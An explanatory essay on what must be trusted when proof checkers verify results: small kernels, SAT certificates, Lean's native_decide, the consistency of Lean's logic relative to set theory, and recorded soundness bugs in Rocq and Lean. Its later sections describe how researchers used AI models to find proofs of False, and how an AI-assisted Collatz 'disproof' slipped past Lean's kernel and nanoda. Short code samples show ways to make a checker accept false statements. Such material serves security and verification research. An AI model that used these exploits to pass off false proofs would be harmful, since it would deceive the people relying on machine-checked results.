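| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| What each machine instruction does | 1,005 |
| How numbers encode instructions | 460 |
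| Axioms and definitions for arithmetic | 160 |
| Axioms and definitions for the logic | 135 |
| What "safe" means | 105 |
| Parser for these definitions | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | 167 |
| Handling of the proof's data structure | 111 |
| Main program, input, output and error messages | 97 |

The first five rows total 1,865 lines and mostly define what the theorem means. The remaining 803 lines are the C program, and only 167 of those do what most people would call proof checking. An auditor of such a system would spend most of their time on the description of the processor.

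Several design decisions kept the total down. The proof arrives as a numbered graph instead of text, so the checker needs no parser for it, and an expression that occurs many times is stored only once. The researchers kept a parser for the trusted definitions because supplying those as a graph would have meant reading 22,270 nodes instead of 1,865 lines. They also wrote out type information in the definitions that software normally fills in, which added 124 lines but kept about 5,000 lines of type-reconstruction code out of the trusted base. The C program uses no library functions and makes only two calls to the operating system, one to read its input and one to quit.

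The compiler still had to be trusted. Appel and colleagues quote an earlier argument that a compiler bug is unlikely to make a checker accept a wrong proof, but reply that an attacker can study the compiler and construct a proof that triggers the bug. Their checker compiled to 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to compare with the source code by hand, although they do not claim to have done so.

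For comparison, they give the size of Java virtual machines, which rely on other checks to run untrusted programs, as 50,000 to 200,000 lines. They also cite a rate of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, even their own system would contain about one such bug. The rate probably overstates the risk for code examined this closely, but a low line count alone doesn't make a checker correct.

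The method has not become routine. *Keel* (2026) describes recent attempts to apply it to eBPF, which lets users load small programs into a running Linux system. One project, ExoBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large. Two others use the solver cvc5 to produce the proofs, but their users must still trust the proof rules and the checker. *Keel* aims to remove both from the trusted base with a formally verified checker.

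### Certificates: using a large tool without trusting it

Proof objects are one kind of certificate, and other software can also produce certificates that let a small checker verify its results. The best-known example is the SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. If the solver finds such values, anyone can confirm them by substitution. If it reports that none exist, it has to supply a refutation, because trying every combination soon becomes impossible.

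Suppose three guests arrive at an inn with two single rooms, A and B. Let *x*, *y* and *z* stand for "the first guest has room A", "the second guest has room A" and "the third guest has room A". If one of these is false, that guest has room B. No two guests can share, which gives six clauses:

```text
1.  x or y            the first two are not both in B
2.  not x or not y    the first two are not both in A
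3.  x or z            the first and third are not both in B
4.  not x or not z    the first and third are not both in A
5.  y or z            the last two are not both in B
6.  not y or not z    the last two are not both in A
```

A solver could report that no allocation exists, with this refutation:

```text
7.  x                 using 1, 3, 6
8.  (empty clause)    using 7, 2, 4, 5
```

To check a line, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and works through the cited clauses in order. For line 7, it assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, clause 3 forces *z* to be true, and clause 6 forbids both from being true. This contradiction means *x* must be true, so the checker adds clause 7 to the list.

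The empty clause contains nothing that could be true, so deriving it shows that the original clauses contradict each other. The checker starts line 8 without an assumption. Clause 7 makes *x* true, clause 2 makes *y* false, and clause 4 makes *z* false. Clause 5 then fails, which means the guests cannot all have a room to themselves.

A faulty solver might report the same result even if clause 6 were removed and the last two guests could share room A. Line 7 would then end without a contradiction, so the checker would reject it.

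This way of drawing forced conclusions is called unit propagation. The LRAT format for refutations lists the clauses to use by number, as in the example, so the checker never has to search.

A certificate is only useful if its checker works. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) deals with programs that count a formula's solutions. An existing, unverified checker reported a wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The cause was a mistake in how it simplified fractions, and changing one line corrected every count that Fichte and Szeider retested.

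Certificate checkers aren't always small. The one in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026), which confirms that automatic rewrites of a program are safe, has 9,921 lines. Each new family of rewrites also adds a list of conditions for people to audit, so the trusted base grows as the tool supports more kinds of rewrites.

### Why kernels grow

HOL Light can have such a small kernel partly because its types are simple. In Lean and Rocq, a type can include a number, as in "lists of length 5". To decide whether a list of length 2 + 3 has this type, the kernel has to calculate 2 + 3. Comparing two types can require running arbitrary functions, so both kernels contain an evaluator for their system's core language.

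Users of these systems also define new types by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel must reject any definition of such an inductive type that would lead to a contradiction, and supply a principle of induction for each type it accepts. Nested inductive types make this harder. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so the definition of "tree" uses the type "list of trees". Lean's kernel translates such a definition into several types that refer to one another without nesting, checks those, and translates the results back. Features like this add much more code than a new arithmetic rule would, and some of the errors found in proof checkers arose in them.

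Speed is another reason. By the definition above, the number 1,000,000 is a million successors of zero, and multiplying two such numbers step by step would take far too long. Lean's kernel therefore stores numbers in binary and uses GMP, a popular arithmetic library, for large calculations. Its users then trust that GMP's results agree with the formal definitions. Appel and colleagues made a similar but smaller addition to their checker, 55 lines of built-in 32-bit arithmetic, which avoided the need for millions of lines of axioms stating individual sums and products.

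Leaving such features out makes proofs longer, and some become too long to check. A kernel is no safeguard if nobody can use it for real mathematics, so its designers have to weigh each gain in speed or convenience against the extra code it requires.

### What `native_decide` adds

Some proofs are mainly calculation. For example, a number can be proved prime by running a program that tries all possible divisors and checking that it returns `true`. Lean's `decide` tactic has the kernel evaluate such a program. This adds nothing to the trusted base, but it is much slower than running compiled code because the kernel works through symbolic expressions.

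The tactic `native_decide` compiles the program to machine code and runs it outside the kernel. If the result is `true`, Lean adds that result as an axiom, which the kernel uses to check the rest of the proof without repeating the calculation. Mario Carneiro said on the Lean forum that this is necessary for tasks too big for the slower, trusted tools, but that kernel computation can do a lot if people use it well.

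Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust Lean's compiler and the runtime code that supports compiled programs. They also have to trust the replacements that library authors attach to functions for speed. Lean's `csimp` attribute requires a proof that the replacement agrees with the original, but `implemented_by` and `extern` do not. The following lines show what can go wrong:

```lean
def yes (_ : Unit) : Bool := true

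@[implemented_by yes]
def no (_ : Unit) : Bool := false

theorem wrong : no () = true := by native_decide
```

The kernel can confirm that `no` returns `false` by definition. The compiled program runs `yes` instead and returns `true`, and Lean records that result as an axiom. The two results contradict, so together they prove any statement. Real libraries use such replacements to make programs faster, but a single wrong replacement could accidentally have the same effect.

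The `#print axioms` command shows whether a proof uses `native_decide`. It used to list a general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, which indicated that the proof depended on compiled code but not where. Before that, James E Hanson recalled on the forum, people could prove things with `native_decide` without Lean detecting it. According to Lean's release notes, since version 4.29 each computation has its own axiom stating the equality obtained. The Riemann Hypothesis proof does not appear to rely on `native_decide`, since the command lists only the three standard axioms for it.

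A related tactic, `bv_decide`, sends statements about fixed-length binary numbers to a SAT solver and checks the solver's refutation certificate with compiled code. Kim Morrison proposed telling users that they don't need to trust the SAT solver at all, but they are trusting the code that checks its certificate.

### Two itemised trusted bases

Two papers from October 2026 show how authors now account for compiled computation. Fichte and Szeider used their method to count the 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols occurs once in every row and column. The proof combines 737 separate counts. Their certificates take up 7.9 terabytes, which is too large for the kernel, and Lean took 90 hours to process them.

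They first proved in Lean that whenever their checker returns `true`, the count is correct. What remains is the claim that it did return `true`, and for that they rely on compiled code. Their account of what readers have to trust comes to this:

- Lean's kernel and its three standard axioms.
- Two further axioms for each of the 737 certificates, 1,474 in all, which record the results of compiled runs.
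- Lean's compiler and runtime, including GMP and the faster versions of library functions that nobody has proved equivalent to the originals.
- The agreement between the precompiled checker and the definitions that the kernel reads, which Lean doesn't test when it loads the checker.
- The code that reads each certificate in blocks, which must return every block exactly once.

The counting program, the certificate generator, the translation program and the certificate files do not have to be trusted, because a fault in any of them can only make the check fail. Fichte and Szeider also tested their checker on more than 12 million small certificates, many of them deliberately damaged, and it accepted only those with the correct count. This is evidence that the compiled checker is correct, but not a proof, and Mathlib does not accept theorems that depend on compiled evaluation.

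*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (Hellwig, 2026) proves a 1996 conjecture about finite fields. The conjecture says that whenever one finite field contains another, the larger one has an element with two useful properties. The Lean version depends on compiled code for its large calculations, and Hellwig lists the compiler, the interpreter and the compiled library code as trusted. It has two additional axioms, which are earlier mathematical results. One is an inequality published by Rosser and Schoenfeld. The other is the part of the conjecture that Garefalakis and Kapetanakis had already proved with the help of their own computer calculation.

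Both of these axioms are published theorems whose proofs a mathematician can read, rather than records of what a program returned. Anyone who formalises one of those proofs can remove that axiom from the list.

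## Whether the logic itself is sound

If the rules of a logic are unsound, a kernel that implements them correctly will still accept proofs of false statements, and so will every other checker that uses the same rules.

A logic is inconsistent if its rules allow proofs of both a statement and its negation. Every statement then has a proof, because a contradiction implies anything. In Lean, an inconsistency would make it possible to construct a term of `False`, a type defined to have none. A logic is unsound if it allows a proof of a statement that is false under its intended meaning. An inconsistent logic is always unsound, but a consistent logic can be unsound too, because a false statement need not contradict anything else the logic can prove.

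### A logic that failed

In 1971 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory with a type of all types, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard then derived a contradiction from this idea, a variant of the Burali-Forti paradox, and Martin-Löf had to abandon it. According to the mathematician Erik Palmgren, every type in the 1971 theory has a term, so every statement has a proof.

That paradox concerns well-orderings. These are orderings that rank any two different objects and in which nobody can keep stepping down forever. The natural numbers in their usual order are an example, while the integers are not, because −1, −2, −3 and so on never ends. One well-ordering is shorter than another if it matches the part of the other that lies below some element. The argument then runs as follows:

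1. If there is a type of all types, the well-orderings together form a type. Ranking them by length, with matching ones counted as the same, gives a well-ordering of that type. Call it Ω.
2. Since Ω is a well-ordering, it is also one of the elements that Ω ranks.
3. Every well-ordering matches the part of Ω that lies below it. Ω therefore matches a part of itself that lies below one of its own elements, which makes it shorter than itself.
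4. This is impossible. The match would send the element Ω to a lower element, that one to a lower one still, and so on forever.

No programming error is involved. A flawless checker for the 1971 theory would have accepted a proof of 0 = 1.

Lean and Rocq avoid the paradox by arranging types in levels called universes. In Lean, `Nat` belongs to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, `Type 1` belongs to `Type 2`, and so on without end. The well-orderings of types in `Type` form a type in `Type 1`, so Ω is not one of the orderings that it ranks, and the second step fails. This blocks the known paradox but doesn't prove that there are no others.

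### Why every consistency proof is relative

A theory that contains basic arithmetic can express its own consistency, because proofs are finite texts and numbers can encode texts. This makes "no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1" a statement about numbers. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that if such a theory is consistent, and a program can list its axioms, the theory cannot prove this statement. Even if a theory did prove it, that would not show the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

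Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that Lean cannot prove. Huỳnh (2021), a newcomer to the Lean forum, asked in *inductive types = set theory?* why nobody had simply proved Lean consistent. Mario Carneiro replied that such proofs always raise the question of what they assume. Mathematicians can prove that Lean is consistent if some other theory is. Such a proof justifies as much confidence in Lean's consistency as they have in the other theory's.

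### Lean measured against set theory

A proof checker's logic is usually judged against ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Carneiro argued in the same thread that set theory is easier to justify than a logic like Lean's, because set theory starts from a few simple axioms and constructs everything else, whereas Lean postulates that inductive types exist.

ZFC is too weak to match Lean, so the comparison adds inaccessible cardinals. A cardinal is the size of a set, and an inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets constructed below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Assuming that such a cardinal exists is therefore enough to prove ZFC consistent, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC cannot prove that one exists if ZFC is consistent. Carneiro counts inaccessible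 cardinals among the weaker assumptions of this kind that set theorists study.

Benjamin Werner's *Sets in types, types in sets* (1997) translated set theory into a type theory like Rocq's and the type theory back into set theory. More universes in the type theory correspond to more inaccessible cardinals in the set theory. Werner represented sets as trees, each consisting of a type and a function that assigns another tree to each element of the type. Two trees represent the same set if every branch of each matches a branch of the other.

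Carneiro's 2019 thesis interprets Lean's logic in set theory, treating each type as a set and each term as an element of that set. A true statement becomes a set with one element, and a false statement becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` in Lean would therefore translate to an element of the empty set, which is a contradiction in set theory.

The three standard axioms also hold under this interpretation:

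- `propext` holds because two statements that imply each other are either both empty or both the same one-element set.
- `Quot.sound` holds because the translation puts related objects into one class.
- `Classical.choice` holds because ZFC has its own axiom of choice.

### How many inaccessible cardinals

Sources disagree about how many inaccessible cardinals the comparison needs. In *Don't trust, verify*, Broekhoff (2025) quotes the abstract of Carneiro's thesis, which uses ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals for each natural number *n*. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino write that there are "infinitely many", which sounds the same but gives a different theory.

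The thesis uses an endless list of axioms: there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, there are at least two, and so on. The single axiom "there are infinitely many" implies everything on the list and also implies that the list is consistent. For every *n*, the sets below inaccessible cardinal number *n* + 1 form a model of ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals, so the first *n* axioms are consistent. A contradiction from the whole list would use only finitely many axioms, so the whole list is consistent too. By Gödel's theorem, the list cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the single axiom is strictly stronger.

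Lean matches the list because each Lean proof is finite and uses finitely many universes, so some fixed number of inaccessible cardinals is enough to translate it. Lean has no universe above all the numbered ones, so it doesn't need the single axiom. Bresolin and Mamino's proof also uses a number *n* that depends on the statement, which suggests that "infinitely many" is shorthand for the list. Both assumptions imply that Lean is consistent, since the single axiom is stronger than the list. But a contradiction from the single axiom would not necessarily show up in Lean.

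Lean can prove `False` if and only if, for some *n*, ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals is contradictory. Carneiro concluded in Huỳnh's thread that it makes no sense to doubt one of these theories more than the other.

### How firm the result is for today's Lean

Carneiro's thesis was about the logic of Lean 3. In *Lean4Lean*, he says that his soundness proof doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, which added nested inductive types and a new rule for when two records are equal. Sebastian Ullrich's dissertation covers some of these changes.

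Carneiro has also found an error in the thesis's proof of unique typing, the property that if a term has two types, the rules make those types equal. The proof sorted derivations into numbered levels and assumed that substituting a term from level *j* into one from level *i* gives a result no higher than the larger of *i* and *j*, but the result can be as high as *i* + *j*. Carneiro still believes unique typing holds but now lists it as a conjecture. According to the abstract, the thesis used unique typing to construct its model in set theory. Carneiro says that soundness is unaffected, because the thesis also gives ways to construct the model without unique typing.

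The evidence that Lean 4's logic is sound is good but has two gaps, and machine-checked soundness proofs are still incomplete. Both gaps are in the argument for consistency, and neither gives a known way to prove a false statement.

The thesis also established some defects that can make Lean's kernel reject a correct proof or run out of time on it, but do not cause it to accept an incorrect one. No program can decide in every case whether two Lean expressions are equal by definition, so the kernel uses a narrower test. This test can find that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C*, yet fail to find that *A* equals *C*. Some calculations also never finish.

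### What consistency alone guarantees

A mathematician may believe that inaccessible cardinals cause no contradiction without believing that they exist. For many theorems, that is enough.

Call a property of numbers checkable if a program can determine, for any given number, whether it has the property. An example is "even, greater than 2, and not the sum of two primes". Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, says that no number has this property. Suppose that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic proves a statement of this form:

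> No number has the checkable property *P*.

Then the statement is true. Suppose it were false, so that some number *k* has the property. The program that checks *k* finishes after finitely many steps, and basic arithmetic can reproduce each step, so the theory proves that *k* has the property. But the theory also proves that no number does, which contradicts its consistency.

The calculation for *k* might take longer than the age of the universe, but the argument only requires that the proof exists. Theorems of this form are true whatever else the theory assumes, even if it has false axioms about infinite sets, as long as no contradiction follows.

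A consistent theory can prove the statement "this program eventually halts" even when the program never halts. This statement means that the program stops within *some* number of steps, and any particular number can be checked. If the program does halt, arithmetic can prove it by tracing the run step by step.

Let *C* be a program that searches all proofs from the usual axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. These axioms are consistent, so *C* runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem they cannot prove that it does. Now add the axiom "*C* halts". If this led to a contradiction, the original axioms would prove that *C* never halts, which they cannot do. The extended theory is therefore consistent, yet it proves the false statement that *C* halts. It also proves its own inconsistency, because *C* halts only if the original axioms prove 0 = 1, and the extended theory includes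 those axioms.

For each number *n*, the extended theory also proves that *C* has not halted after *n* steps. The theory remains consistent only because a proof is finite and cannot go through infinitely many cases one by one.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Engineers make a similar distinction between safety and liveness properties. Safety means that the system never reaches a bad state, such as the lights at a crossing being green in both directions. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting car getting a green light.

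If the model of the crossing is an ordinary program, a number can encode any finite series of sensor readings, and another program can replay the readings to check whether both lights turn green. The safety property is then that no number encodes a series leading to a bad state, so the logic only has to be consistent for a proof of the property to be trusted. This doesn't automatically apply to models that use exact real numbers, for example for a car's position, because there may be no finite calculation that settles whether a state is bad.

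The liveness property is that every car eventually gets a green light. A violation is an endless run in which some car waits forever. No finite part of such a run proves the violation, since the light might still change. A proof of the property therefore requires a logic that is also sound for statements of this more complicated form.

Engineers can often avoid this by setting a deadline. "Every waiting car gets a green light within 90 seconds" is a safety property, because 90 seconds of a recorded run are enough to expose a violation. A claim that a program halts on every input also has the protected form if it includes a step limit calculated from the input. The version with a deadline is usually more useful too, since the liveness property permits any finite wait, however long.

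### The Riemann Hypothesis and the twin primes

The Riemann Hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the zeros of a function on the complex numbers, which doesn't look like a statement about checkable properties. But in 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to the following inequality for every positive whole number *n*:

σ(*n*) ≤ *H*<sub>*n*</sub> + e<sup>*H*<sub>*n*</sub></sup> ln *H*<sub>*n*</sub>

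Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and *H*<sub>*n*</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, while the right side is about 28.32. If the inequality fails for some *n*, calculating the right side to enough decimal places will reveal it. The argument for checkable properties relies only on the fact that a finite calculation can confirm a counterexample.

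Suppose that Lean's logic proves the Riemann Hypothesis. Lagarias's proof is ordinary mathematics, which Lean can also express, so the logic proves the inequality for every *n*. If the logic is consistent, the inequality is true, so the Riemann Hypothesis is true too. Someone who rejects inaccessible cardinals but accepts that they cause no contradiction therefore cannot object to the 2026 proof on the grounds of Lean's logic.

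The twin prime conjecture says that for every number there is a larger prime *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. Given a starting number, a program can search for such a pair, but if there is none, it runs forever without showing that none exists. A proof in a logic that is merely consistent would therefore not settle the conjecture.

Bresolin and Mamino use the twin prime conjecture to explain why it isn't enough to know that Lean is consistent if set theory is. ZFC is consistent if and only if ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent, but a proof of the conjecture in the second theory would hardly persuade anyone. They therefore prove the stronger result that Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The twin prime conjecture is such a statement, so anyone who accepts what this set theory proves about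 numbers has to accept a Lean proof of the conjecture.

The proof depends on Lean and set theory having the same natural numbers. Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean's `Nat` matches the natural numbers in Werner's trees, and that it also matches those in set theory when translated by Carneiro's method, so a statement keeps its meaning when translated between the two theories. They checked the match with Werner's trees in Lean itself. A similar argument appears in the forum thread *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute, 2025). One participant, James E Hanson, expected the agreement to extend far beyond numbers, but not to theorems whose statements mention `Classical.choice`. That axiom supplies an element without determining which one, so the element might differ between the two theories.

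### Axioms added by users

All of these results apply to Lean with its three standard axioms. They may no longer hold if a user declares a fourth, because that creates a different logic.

A harmful axiom can look plausible. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every *n* greater than 1, at least half of the numbers up to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. This is true for every *n* that anyone could have tried by hand, but it fails at 906,150,257. If someone had added the conjecture to a proof assistant as an axiom, the logic would have become inconsistent, because arithmetic proves that this counterexample exists. The same is true of any false axiom of the form "no number has property P", where P is checkable.

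An axiom can also be safe in one logic and fatal in another. Homotopy type theory, a branch of type theory, has an axiom called univalence. It turns any one-to-one correspondence between two types into a proof that the types are equal, and converting a term along that equality applies the correspondence. Lean 2 supported homotopy type theory, but Lean 3 dropped it, as Broekhoff notes. A very small part of univalence is enough to break today's Lean:

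```lean
axiom swap : Bool = Bool
axiom swap_true : cast swap true = false
```

Under these axioms, `Bool`, the type of `true` and `false`, equals itself in a way that exchanges its two terms. This causes no contradiction in homotopy type theory, where two types can be equal in several ways. Lean, however, treats all proofs of the same statement as identical, so `swap` is the same as the trivial proof that `Bool` equals itself. Converting `true` along the trivial proof gives `true`, but by the second axiom the result is `false`. So `true = false`, and any statement can then be proved.

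Users can reintroduce Girard's paradox by adding certain axioms. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, Rocq's standard library contains a proof that axioms expressing the kind of circularity Girard exploited lead to a contradiction. Rocq's own rules are unaffected, because the contradiction depends on those axioms.

A false axiom does less damage if it causes no contradiction. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in Lean's logic with its three standard axioms, and someone adds the axiom that this program halts. If the standard logic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but it causes no contradiction, because otherwise the standard logic would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So whenever the extended logic proves that no number has some checkable property, the theorem is true, but its theorems saying that a program eventually halts may be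 false. Relying on this distinction requires first establishing that the axiom is consistent with the rest of the logic, and by Gödel's theorem that again requires outside assumptions.

Authors who need an unproved result can avoid most of this by making it a hypothesis of their theorem instead of an axiom. Hellwig could have stated the theorem about finite fields as "if these two published results hold, then the conjecture holds". The proof would then need only Lean's standard axioms. If one of the published results turned out to be wrong, the conditional theorem would still be true but would no longer establish the conjecture, and no other theorem in the library would be affected.

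## Errors found in proof checkers

A sound logic only helps if the kernel applies its rules correctly, and the kernel, like any program, can contain bugs. A soundness error is a bug that makes a checker accept a proof of `False`, and therefore of any other statement.

Many bugs in proof checkers are not soundness errors. If a checker crashes or runs out of memory, it gives no verdict, so it doesn't accept a false theorem. For example, a short proof could once make Lean's kernel calculate a number that filled many gigabytes. The developers have since set a limit of 128 MB, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Rejecting a correct proof isn't a soundness error either, although it wastes the author's time.

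A proof checker can also have a flaw in its logic, like the one in Martin-Löf's 1971 theory. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, a public list kept by Rocq's developers, includes one such case. Rocq's rule for recursive functions contradicted propositional extensionality (`propext` in Lean), which one of Rocq's own libraries assumed. The code applied the rule correctly, so in October 2014 the developers made the rule itself stricter.

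The same bug can cause both crashes and soundness errors. If a bug allows a proof to overwrite the checker's memory, most such proofs will crash the program, but an attacker may be able to construct one that changes the verdict.

### Rocq's record before the AI searches

The copy of the list that came with Coq 8.20 goes back to version 8.0 and has 55 entries, 49 of which the developers had fixed.

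| Part of the system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evaluation and comparison of terms | 19 |
| Universe levels | 7 |
| Typing rules, including the check on recursive functions | 6 |
| Conflicts with axioms and errors in libraries | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Access to the fields of records | 3 |
| Other fixed errors | 3 |
| Errors not yet fixed, in various parts | 6 |

Most of the evaluation errors come from attempts to make the kernel faster. Rocq's kernel can evaluate terms symbolically, translate them into bytecode, or compile them to machine code through OCaml. In early releases of version 8.5, the translation into OCaml gave the names `α` and `__U03b1_` the same spelling. Two different objects could therefore be treated as the same, which was enough to make true equal to false. Another error affected types with more than 256 constructors, which are the basic ways of building an element. The bytecode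 evaluator could treat two of these constructors as the same, although different constructors provably give different elements in Rocq's logic.

Errors in universe levels can bring back Girard's paradox. In three releases, the kernel simplified the level `Set+2` to `Set+1`, merging two levels that must stay distinct. The demonstration of this error uses Hurkens's shorter version of the paradox.

Some errors went unfixed for years. Four entries go back to a single change that a developer made on 23 May 2006, mainly so that one definition could be used at several universe levels. Developers fixed one of these errors in 2011, another in 2014 and the other two in August and November 2019. The August repair missed the last error, which was discovered only afterwards.

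Some entries on the list would not allow a proof of `False`. Two of the unfixed ones concern Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command (the counterpart of Lean's `#print axioms`), which in some cases didn't report that the author had switched off a check.

No entry names a published theorem that was invalidated by one of these errors. The list wasn't designed to track such cases, but Coq's risk notes suggest why they are at least rare. Many of the notes describe an error as unlikely to occur by chance, or as requiring a special plugin. However, one error, which the developers rated "critical", made all calculations with a library for large numbers wrong on 32-bit machines. Even that error would not necessarily have led anyone to a false theorem, and many theorems with a faulty proof are true and have another proof.

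### Claude's search for proofs of False

The check on recursive functions, meaning functions that call themselves, has been a repeated source of trouble. Suppose that Rocq accepted this definition:

```text
f(n) = f(n) + 1
```

In an ordinary programming language, a call to *f* would run forever. In a proof assistant, the definition is also an equation between natural numbers, so *f*(0) = *f*(0) + 1, and subtracting *f*(0) from both sides gives 0 = 1.

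Rocq's guard checker rejects such definitions by requiring every recursive call to use a smaller part of the original input, such as the rest of a list. No program can recognise all functions that eventually finish, so the guard checker uses an approximation. Its developers have tried to make it accept as many harmless functions as possible. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the original version in the 1990s, and several people have extended it since. It has no exact abstract specification, so formal proofs about it are not yet possible. The changelog for Rocq 9.1, from September 2025, lists fixes for three inconsistencies in the guard checker. In one, the checker had looked for forbidden calls only in the argument that has to shrink.

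In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of `False` in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean, with hints from experts about where to look. Claude found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (Chris Bailey's Lean checker, written in Rust), one in lean4lean (Mario Carneiro's checker, written in Lean itself), and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that Claude had received more precise hints for Rocq, so the numbers do not show that Lean is safer.

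The security company VulnCheck has published advisories on two guard-checker errors that it credits to Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* concerns a group of functions that call one another inside a larger recursive function. The guard checker has to identify which inputs stay the same throughout the recursion, because it can keep treating those as small. It checked only the calls that a function made to itself. If the functions called only each other, it found no call that changed an input, so it treated every input as staying the same. An input could then grow with each call while the guard checker still counted it as small.

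VulnCheck's *guard checker accepts fixpoint passed as a higher order argument* describes a similar error. A recursive function could pass itself to a second recursive function, which then called it on a value that was not smaller. The guard checker detected such calls inside ordinary definitions, but it did not follow calls through recursive functions.

Rocq 9.2.0, released in March 2026, fixed both errors. The one involving functions that call one another required no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions`, which lists the axioms a proof depends on, reported nothing unusual.

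### An error that needed hostile code inside Lean

Nobody reported a soundness error in the kernel of any Lean 3 release. The Lean 4 kernel has more features, and in July 2026 its developers released two urgent fixes within a week.

Patrick Hulin found one of the errors, number 14484, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The error involved free variables, which stand for things introduced temporarily during an argument, as in "let *x* be an even number". A finished definition must not contain any, because it would then depend on an assumption that no longer applies. The kernel checked for free variables in theorems and ordinary definitions, but not in opaque definitions, whose contents it never unfolds in later proofs.

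A Lean file can contain programs, such as tactics, that run while Lean processes the file. Such a program could exploit the error only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the error gave attackers no new opportunity, because hostile code in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The error did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

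### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The other July error was more serious because it also worked against comparator. It was discovered through the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a rule applied repeatedly to a positive whole number. The rule halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually leads to 1.

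On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI and containing no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

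The error was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. Here is another harmless example:

```lean
inductive Pair (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → α → Pair α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Pair Tree 3 → Tree
```

A `Pair` contains two objects of type `α`. It also has a phantom parameter `n`, a number that appears in the name of the type but not in anything a pair contains. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node with a pair of smaller trees.

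To check `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Pair Tree 3` with an auxiliary type, roughly like this:

```lean
mutual
  inductive Tree where
    | leaf : Tree
    | node : PairTree → Tree
  inductive PairTree where
    | mk : Tree → Tree → PairTree
end
```

The number 3 does not appear in the simplified version, because the contents of a pair never mention it. The kernel type-checked only this version, so it never checked the 3. If someone replaced the 3 with an expression that breaks the typing rules, the kernel would still accept the declaration.

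In Kumar's proof, the hidden expression read a field of one kind of record from a value of an unrelated kind. This lets a value pass as the wrong type, which makes it possible to prove `False`. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* treats this mismatch as part of the flaw in Lean's kernel. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which checks that the error does not return, the mismatch is only the means of exploiting the flaw, which is that the kernel did not check the parameter.

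Ordinary Lean files could not trigger the error, because the front end, which includes the elaborator, checks every argument before passing a declaration to the kernel. An attacker had to write a program that sent the declaration to the kernel directly. The kernel is supposed to catch this kind of mistake on its own, but in practice it had relied on the elaborator, so years of ordinary use never exposed the missing check.

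The defect was only in the program. The rules of Lean's logic require the parameter to have the right type, so the arguments for that logic's consistency are unaffected.

### Why an outdated nanoda accepted it too

The original Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which Lean's developers describe as the main external checker. Nanoda did examine the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated error, it did not verify the name of the record type when an expression read a field from a record. It therefore accepted the bad expression.

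Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. In the account skybrian quotes, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both errors surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

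The attack had to exploit two different errors to pass both programs, so the second checker made it harder. An up-to-date version of that checker would have stopped the Collatz proof. Lean4lean offered less protection because its code for inductive types follows the official kernel's and had the same gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

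### Repairs and new findings since August

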